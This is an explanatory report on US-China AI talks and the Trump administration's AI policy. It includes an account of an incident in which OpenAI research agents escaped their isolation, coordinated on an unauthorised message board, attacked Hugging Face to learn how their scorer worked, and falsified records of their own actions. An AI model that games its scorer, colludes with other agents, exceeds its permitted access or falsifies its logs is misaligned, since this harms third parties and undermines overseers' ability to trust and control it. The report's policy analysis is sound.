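# Talks between the United States, China and other governments on superintelligence, and the Trump administration's pro-industry AI policy

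## What are governments being asked to discuss?

In 2026 the United States and China resumed official talks on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence (AI), which their diplomats had last discussed in Geneva in May 2024. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to resume the talks at a summit in Beijing in May. At a second summit in Washington in September, they set up a standing dialogue and an incident channel, a direct line for each government to warn the other of serious AI incidents.

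Before the United Nations General Assembly met in September, leaders of more than 20 other countries, mostly European, went further and asked for binding safety measures on advanced AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' as leaders jostle over dangers*. Several of these countries are middle powers, meaning states other than the US and China with enough wealth, technology or diplomatic weight to influence AI rules. Neither Washington nor Beijing endorsed the request, and Trump told the Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

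Two ambiguous terms make the talks hard to follow. Officials in Washington now use "super intelligence" for every kind of AI, while researchers use it for a machine that nobody has yet shown to exist. "Talks on AI" can mean anything from exchanging test results to limiting what companies may build.

### The basic terms

Superintelligence, as researchers use the word, is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher at the University of California San Diego cited in Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*, includes scientific discovery, mathematics, software development and practical reasoning among those tasks. Because the definition requires breadth, a program that beats every human at chess or at proving theorems does not qualify on that ground alone. In February 2026 Chen thought superintelligence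 might be about five years away. By September he thought it could arrive within a year, though he said that confirming its arrival would take much broader testing. One philosopher's estimate is weak evidence about a date, but a revision of that size in seven months helps explain the hurry to discuss superintelligence.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change and somebody has to decide which ones qualify. Under an order that Trump signed in June 2026, the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, is to judge new models against a secret benchmark, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. That may work for a domestic programme, but two rival states could hardly base a shared rule on a test that only one of them can see. A lead at the frontier is also hard to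 keep, because developers who are behind can narrow the gap by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, often without its developer's permission.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing much of the work of building more capable successors, so that each generation helps produce the next one sooner. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, believes this has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that it was the main reason AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. Gordon Goldstein treats it as a threshold still ahead in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. A treaty that took effect "once recursive self-improvement begins" would therefore start with a dispute over whether it had already begun.

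Goldstein does report some of Anthropic's own measurements. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, and AI models wrote 80% of its code. Code is a loose proxy for progress, since more code need not lead to proportionally more discoveries. The pace of progress also depends on compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. They measure the total compute for a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

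Anthropic worries about misalignment, the tendency of a model to pursue ends that its developers did not intend. Such behaviour is rare in present models, but the company fears it could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control.

### The events that brought AI to heads of state

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its ability to hack. Goldstein calls it the most powerful cyber weapon in history and credits it with finding more than ten thousand flaws in software that its owners believed was highly secure, though the number of flaws doesn't measure how much damage an attacker could do with them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, pointed out in May that both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found vulnerabilities that experts had missed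 for decades. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that criminals or hostile states could use AI to attack American banks at scale.

Carnegie's commentary, published just before the Beijing summit, argued for putting AI on the agenda. It said that Chinese models would soon have comparable abilities and that people anywhere can misuse a model, whether it was developed in San Francisco or Shenzhen. On this view, neither country can protect its banks and power grids by supervising only its own companies.

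The second event, in July, involved no human attacker. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards when the models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI traced the incident mainly to a research model that it had kept for internal use.

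The fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on 26 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI studying agents, which are running copies of a model that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of these and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Roughly 700 of these agents went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face.

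OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks with no solution, and these agents began looking for ways to fool the automated program that scored them. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would be useful to the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was gathering pace quickly took part. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores to get information for the others.

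Wijk and colleagues also found that at least a fifth of the agents in their data showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records they evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small in scale. Where the agents gave a reason, it was to deceive the scorer rather than human overseers.

These findings have limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, though the authors say they marked any removal that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI's own inquiry was still running, and the investigators looked mostly at a single week. The head counts are based on a large body of raw records, but the account of motives relies on what the agents wrote as they worked, which is informative and yet may not fully explain what they did.

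People disagree about how much the incident matters. Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that a more capable group of agents with the same disposition might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He heads a rival company and did not explain how he arrived at that timeframe. Cotra, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" and perhaps the last. At the UN in September, Trump likened people who expect AI to kill everyone to those who had warned of catastrophe from global warming.

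The two events pose different problems for diplomats. Mythos raised the danger of misuse by criminals and terrorists, who are a common enemy for governments. The Hugging Face attack raised the danger of a company losing control of its own product. To discuss that danger, a government has to talk about the failings of firms it is counting on to beat its rival. Such an attack could also be misunderstood. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would have seen an attack coming from an American company's computers and could not easily have told whether it was accidental or deliberate.

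### "Super intelligence" and superintelligence

AI was already on the General Assembly's agenda when it opened. In his speech there on 22 September, Trump renamed it "super intelligence", complaining that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reported that he had been polling his social media followers about a new name, and that "superior intelligence" had won at least one poll. Walker asked the White House whether Trump had meant to invoke the existing concept of superintelligence and got no immediate reply.

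A week later Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that this changes little, because for now SI has the same meaning that US law already gives to artificial intelligence. Statutes also keep the old term, private companies may call the technology what they like, and the order carries no penalties. Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until late November, to send the President a proposed legal definition of SI. Only Congress could enact it, and the order does not require anyone to publish the proposal.

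The existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, broadly covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set. It includes spam filters and software that scores loan applications, and would include superintelligence if anyone builds it. Simon Coghlan, who lectures on digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, called the renaming misleading because it blurs the line between today's chatbots and systems far beyond human ability, including in debates over how to govern the most advanced systems, according to remarks relayed by Hindustan Times.

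The new name entered diplomacy within days. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that after the Washington summit the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and stated that the two leaders had agreed to use the term. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it, an account that Mint observed China had neither confirmed nor denied. In *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said only that China attached importance to the US position and respected the American choice of words. Xinhua's bulletin on the agreement, *Urgent* (2026), called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. China has accepted that Americans will say "SI", but there is no public sign that it has adopted the term itself.

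The title of the dialogue doesn't show what is on its agenda. "SI" is a broad term, so officials could truthfully report progress on it whether they had spent years discussing only deepfakes and bank fraud or had devoted every session to superintelligence. Anyone judging the talks has to look at what the two sides propose to do.

### Four kinds of joint action

Exchanging information is the least demanding way for governments to cooperate. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical best practices on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and the reliability of AI systems, without a negotiated text. The exchange would exclude export controls, the US rules that forbid the sale of advanced chips or chipmaking equipment abroad or require a licence for it. Neither side would have to give up anything it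 is building, which is both the attraction and the weakness of so narrow a programme.

Governments can also promise to warn each other of incidents through channels like the one Trump and Xi agreed on in September, which some people have compared to the Cold War "red telephone". Such a channel would help most in a case like July's, if agents crossed a border and the government on the other side had to decide quickly whether it was under attack. But governments would have to agree on what to warn each other about. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough, or what each side would tell the other. Agreement is harder because "SI" is so broad that an "SI incident" could be a crashed delivery drone or an escaped frontier model.

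A ban on particular uses goes further, since it rules out something a government might want to do. In November 2024 Xi and Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, affirmed in a joint statement that humans and not AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no inspections, and it left both countries free to build AI of any power as long as humans kept control of that decision. A ban of this kind suits dangers that come from how people use a system, but it would have done nothing about the Hugging Face attack, which nobody ordered.

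Limits on development itself restrict what anyone may build, whatever the intended use. They include pacing, which slows the growth of AI capabilities, and a pause, which halts the training of more capable models for a set time or until developers meet some condition. Amodei's September plan is an example of pacing. It begins with outside evaluators working inside each company, moves on to common standards and limits among companies in democracies, and ends with democratic governments trying to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

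Amodei warns about verification in that last step, meaning how each party checks that the others are keeping the agreement. A country that secretly ignored a development limit might gain a lead over everyone who observed it, so an unverified promise is worth much less here than in an exchange of safety methods. Anthropic made a related point in June, arguing that a meaningful slowdown would have to involve well-resourced laboratories in several countries.

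The September agreement provides for an exchange of views and for warnings. Trump had made his position on anything stronger known before Xi arrived. He wrote that SI would be a big topic, but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China felt the same. Xi was more guarded at the White House. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes him on a responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control", but he did not say what that would require of either country.

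## What is the Trump administration's AI policy, and why does it favour industry?

Trump's wish to leave SI "exactly where it is" fits his administration's domestic policy since January 2025, which is that American companies should build AI quickly and under few binding rules because China is trying to overtake them. Trump has made most of this policy through executive orders, which are instructions from the President to federal agencies. He generally cannot use an executive order to put new duties on private companies unless Congress has already given him that power by law. The duties in his AI orders therefore fall almost entirely on officials.

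### From Biden's order to the AI Action Plan

When Trump returned to office, the main federal document on AI safety was Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It required fairly little of AI companies. Developers had to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP and share the results of their safety tests, but officials could not use the order to stop a release. Trump revoked it on his first day, 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

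Three days later he signed a replacement, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered that goal. Until those changes could be made, agencies had to grant every available exemption. The order placed no duties on companies and created no new safeguards. It gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write a plan.

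In the AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the advisers call the AI race "America's to win" and argue that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. The plan makes recommendations to agencies on innovation, infrastructure such as data centres, and diplomacy and security. A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, sorts these recommendations by the office responsible. The White House science office, for example, was to ask which federal regulations hinder AI, and to encourage open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The advisers treated safety mostly as a research subject, and the same office was to plan for research on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs.

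On the day the plan came out, Trump signed orders to speed up permits for data centres, promote exports of American AI and keep what he called "woke AI" out of federal agencies. The last order was an early sign that he would tell developers what their models should produce, at least when the government was the customer.

### The order against state laws

With so few federal rules, states wrote their own. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In December 2025 Trump moved against state regulation in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argued that fifty sets of rules burden companies, especially start-ups, and that some states make developers build ideological bias into their models. He cited a Colorado ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force models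 to give false results to avoid treating protected groups differently.

A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits and federal funding. The Attorney General had to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones, and states with laws on the list were to lose part of their federal broadband funding, as far as the law allows. Other agencies had to consider withholding grants from a state unless it agreed not to pass such a law, or not to enforce one it already had. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI.

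The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law. States were still legislating in June 2026, as Pillsbury noted.

The objection to having fifty different sets of state AI rules is reasonable, and the United States would need a national standard anyway if it wanted to make commitments abroad. But Trump asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard and set out to weaken state rules before any federal rule existed to replace them. If he had succeeded quickly, developers of frontier models would have had hardly any binding safety duties in the United States.

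### The June 2026 order

The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model pushed the administration towards some form of oversight. Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May 2026 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor and his former AI adviser, objected, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). O'Brien's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that Trump was concerned the policy could weaken America's technological lead. On 2 June he privately signed a milder version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which cut the maximum review period before a new model's release from the draft's 90 days to 30.

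Agencies must obey the order. It gave them 30 days to prioritize defending their own computer systems, and it required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse through which companies and officials find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

Developers can choose whether to take part. A company may ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides using the secret benchmark. If it is, the company may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that the scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

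The Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, pointed out that a major developer could decline to take part, that the criteria could be too narrow and that the review could be too short to find the risks. The benchmark also measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that deceives its developers, would not qualify on those grounds. The government reviews models shortly before release, so it might never review one that a company keeps for internal use, like the main model in July's attack on Hugging Face.

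Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and frequent critic of Trump.

### The argument for racing

Trump defended this light touch most fully in September, after Amodei called for a slowdown and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. On 13 September, Trump told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres was making only China happy. He also phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang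 was on stage at a conference, and called the whole matter "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

Trump and his allies have made a serious argument against new AI rules, though it is scattered across posts and interviews. They say advanced AI may decide which country is richest and best armed, and that the first country to build it may be able to keep the others behind. In their view, an American rule would bind only American companies, so the United States would lose its lead without anyone becoming safer, because Chinese companies could still build the same dangerous systems. They add that prosecutors and regulators can already punish harm, and that a company frightened by what it sees in its own laboratory can stop work without waiting for a law.

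Trump also has a simpler reason to protect the AI industry, whatever he thinks about China, because he takes credit for economic growth. The Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) reports that AI construction has accounted for a large share of growth in his second term, and that stocks slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay. Trump wrote "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" that day.

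### How much would the winner win?

A decisive lead is most plausible if recursive self-improvement is real. A country whose AI could improve itself might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close, and then use it to break into rivals' networks or design superior weapons.

Trump can't easily argue that AI could put one country permanently ahead, because he denies the danger that comes with it. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," he told Huang. A system that powerful could also do terrible harm if its developers lost control of it, and the country that built it first would not have won anything.

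If AI is instead a huge but more ordinary technology, "bigger than the industrial revolution" in Trump's phrase, there may be no point at which one country wins for good. Britain led the industrial revolution, and other countries caught up. A few months' delay would then mean losing some income and influence, which is a much weaker reason to refuse safety rules.

Leads in AI have also been hard to keep. The Straits Times reports that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Z.AI have narrowed the gap with the best American models, and theft could narrow it further. Racing faster does not help much if a rival can steal the results, so spending more on security might protect the lead better than spending more on extending it.

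Trump's claim that the United States is leading "by a lot" is also hard to reconcile with his refusal to slow down, because a larger lead gives the country more time for testing. He could answer that nobody knows how large the lead is or how fast China would catch up. That is a fair objection to a long pause, but a weak one to a few extra weeks of checks.

### Do rules slow only the side that obeys them?

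House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". In November Trump added that "China has no guardrails", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. Taken literally, this is wrong, since China has an AI safety governance framework, which it updated on 14 September. But Beijing did not design those safeguards to hold back its own developers, The Straits Times explains, and it has rejected any suggestion of a slowdown. Trump therefore has a point about speed, which is his concern here.

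The strength of this argument depends on the rule. A unilateral ban on training larger models would slow the United States down, but an outside auditor can work while a company trains its next model, and a duty to report incidents causes little delay.

The argument is also not a reason to reject a limit that both countries accept and can check. Altman drew this distinction when he endorsed pacing. He wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness, and that the help his company needed from government was with "international coordination".

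Trump has shown little interest in providing it. On 29 September, days after he and Xi agreed on the incident channel, he said of cooperation with China, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) also quotes his view that the race has a winner, a loser and no "second place". A leading country has more to lose from a limit than one that is behind, but it also has more to bargain with, and it will have to negotiate on worse terms if it waits until its lead has shrunk.

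### Is existing law enough?

Trump says the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. The June order uses some of that power by requiring the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud.

These laws suit cases where a criminal uses a model to attack a bank, but they are a poor fit for the Hugging Face attack because no person ordered it, and criminal guilt usually depends on what someone knew or intended.

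Civil lawsuits might fill part of the gap. Sacks warned the companies that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack. That threat gives them good reason to be careful. But courts award damages only after the harm, and a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Amodei thinks the swarm of agents he fears could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or more. The prospect of compensation offers little protection against a loss of that size, or one that kills people.

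The administration's conduct is further evidence that existing law is inadequate. When it wanted to restrict a dangerous model in June, it had no AI safety statute to use, so it used export law instead, and lawyers are still arguing about the results.

### Sacks and the motives of the companies

Sacks, who now co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, replied that Amodei and Altman should "go ahead" and slow down. He wrote that he supported their decision if their unreleased models were scary enough, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

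A company can act alone, as OpenAI did on 28 September when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman said the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". But a company that holds back on its own may lose customers and investors to those that don't, and the danger remains while any of them carries on. The obvious remedy is for companies to slow down together, but they may well need permission, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei had asked Washington for a waiver for this purpose.

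Instead, Trump signed a voluntary accord on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team test its controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them and have a board committee make sure problems get fixed. According to Kumari, in *US AI accord*, companies are also asked to make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. That clause responds directly to the summer's events.

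Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) observed. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. The text says it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law, so Trump has endorsed the possibility of regulation, though not any particular rule.

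Sacks also accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies help write and newer rivals struggle to meet. Vice President JD Vance had a similar suspicion. He found it odd that so many AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them" and said it felt like a Trojan horse.

The suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than small ones. But whether a rule favours large companies depends on how it is drafted. One that applied only above a high level of compute or capability would cover Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but not most start-ups.

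Sacks's objection is that regulation would entrench the leading companies, but Trump suggests it could ruin them. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rule is unlikely to do both, so if both men are right, they are probably right about different rules.

Sacks's accusation that the companies want to avoid liability is perhaps his weakest point. If they fear ruinous lawsuits, they must think a damaging attack is a real possibility, which supports their warning. Huang, who dismisses AI risks as overblown, also has a stake in the debate, because he would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. Neither his self-interest nor Amodei's shows whether the danger is real.

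### Interventions against individual companies

The administration's orders fit the label "pro-industry" much better than its treatment of Anthropic does. The Defense Department has been in a legal fight with the company since February 2026, and the administration has defended in federal court its decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". According to the Center for American Progress, the dispute began when Anthropic tried to negotiate the terms of a contract for AI services on classified systems. OpenAI signed its own contract for such work the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

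A second clash came on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order that disclaimed any licensing scheme. The Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that the company now needed an export licence before any foreign national could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

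The government apparently believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find too. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases of frontier models. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders had little way to judge who was right. The company did want the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

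The letter's legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled technology. Its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had held that using software remotely, without a transfer of code or technology, is not an export. One provision the department cited concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet the letter covered all foreigners worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

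The department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and on 30 June it lifted all the restrictions, which had been in place for 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

OpenAI had meanwhile shown its next model, GPT-5.6, to the government. At officials' request, it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners, which Altman called "bad news". He got approval for a general launch in July. The Center for American Progress concludes that the United States now in effect has a licensing system, in which the President decides who may release a model and when. These two cases don't fully prove that, since both restrictions lasted only weeks and officials may have been improvising in an emergency. But OpenAI was hardly free to refuse the officials' request, because it had just seen its rival lose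 its best products overnight.

More evidence for the Center's view came in December. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them did. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause. VandeHei also reported that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models, and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

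Trump's public language had also softened by then. In a CBS interview after the November midterm elections, which the Democrats won, he said "I don't mind guardrails" and that he was open to working with Democrats on them. He still opposed rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He did not name any guardrail he would accept, so the remark is better evidence of a change in politics than in policy.

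### Control by decision, not by rule

The administration has been willing to control AI, but Trump has resisted doing so through standing rules, which would tell companies in advance what they must do and would also bind officials. Within six months, the administration restricted two models, delayed a third and asked companies to stop a line of research. In the post where he called a strong president the only guardrail, Trump boasted that his administration had stopped "Dario (Anthropic!)" from doing bad or potentially bad things (fuller text quoted in Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*).

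Case-by-case decisions have some advantages. The technology changes every few months, so a threshold written into law this year may be useless the next, and officials can act the same day they learn of a dangerous flaw. But this discretion is easy to abuse, particularly in secret. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family had invested. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would find it hard to tell because the framework is unpublished and the benchmark is classified.

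The interventions also had a narrower purpose than the slowdown Amodei wants. They concerned who could use a model, when the public would get it, and one branch of mathematics with obvious uses in espionage. None is known to have stopped a company from training a more capable general-purpose model. The administration has been consistent on the overall pace of development, and Trump promised in September to "never stifle the growth" of AI.

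Washington has shown that it can get a frontier model switched off within hours, an ability that any agreement with China on limits would need. But it has no published rule that it could offer to apply to its own companies in exchange for a similar one in China. Beijing would have little reason to trust a restraint that depends on one president's judgement and that he can lift after 18 days.

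## Who in the United States wants limits, and what power do they have?

Only a president can conclude an agreement with another government, so Trump has more say than anyone else over whether the United States accepts international limits on AI. Americans who want such limits have to persuade him, wait for his successor, or use whatever power they have in companies, Congress and the states. Some of them want to prohibit superintelligence, some want to slow the work that leads to it, and some want only to prepare to slow it later.

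### The call for a prohibition

The most far-reaching demand comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Bloomberg reported on in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (22 October 2025), calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The institute uses "superintelligence" much as researchers do, so the prohibition would not cover today's chatbots.

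Both conditions are vague, because the statement gives no measure of consensus or buy-in and names no authority to judge them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it only demanded adequate safety measures and was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Whether he is right depends on how soon scientists could agree, since the prohibition would be permanent in practice if they never did.

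The signatories matter more than the drafting. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders and an AI adviser to the Pope. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed from the American right. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and formerly the country's highest-ranking officer. Signatories from abroad include the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Prince Harry. The count has since reached 71,390, including 5,000 who signed the same text through another campaign group. But the best-known officials among them had already left office and could do little except persuade.

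The institute published a national US poll with the statement. In it, 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show that, because people who don't support the status quo may be undecided or want only modest rules. The poll also came from an advocacy organisation, and support might fall if people expected China to continue development alone.

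Americans have firmer views about data centres. In a Gallup survey in March 2026, seven in ten opposed building them in their area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). Many opponents may be worried about electricity bills, which an agreement with China would not lower.

### The petition from inside the companies

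On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research and that society might need "the option to buy time". Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development.

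The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had spoken to many of them and said "they don't want a pause" but do want to be able to have one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This modest request helped the petition spread. It opened with 1,171 names and later reached 1,324, by Willison's account, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

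The signatories were still a small part of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a tally that put them at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, using rough headcounts from LinkedIn. Hardly anyone from Musk's xAI seems to have signed. But the signatories are senior enough that the petition is hard to dismiss as the work of outsiders who misunderstand the technology. In September one of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

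Signatories meant different things by pacing. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wanted to be ready for a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan before he joined OpenAI, said he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for it would be negligent. He thought the United States and China would be enough to start with. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more exactly, as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction may build AI above a specified level of capability. That definition is closer to something officials could negotiate, though they would still have to choose the level.

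Altman said the day after publication that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Those officials had strong economic reasons to resist. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%, so a credible plan to slow development might lower share prices.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei had signed the petition, and in September he went further and asked companies to slow down now. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those failures directly. He believes an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

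Amodei's first step is to embed outside evaluators, such as METR, in every frontier company, with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. He compares them to bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's own staff. Such evaluators might have noticed the agents OpenAI was running internally that attacked Hugging Face.

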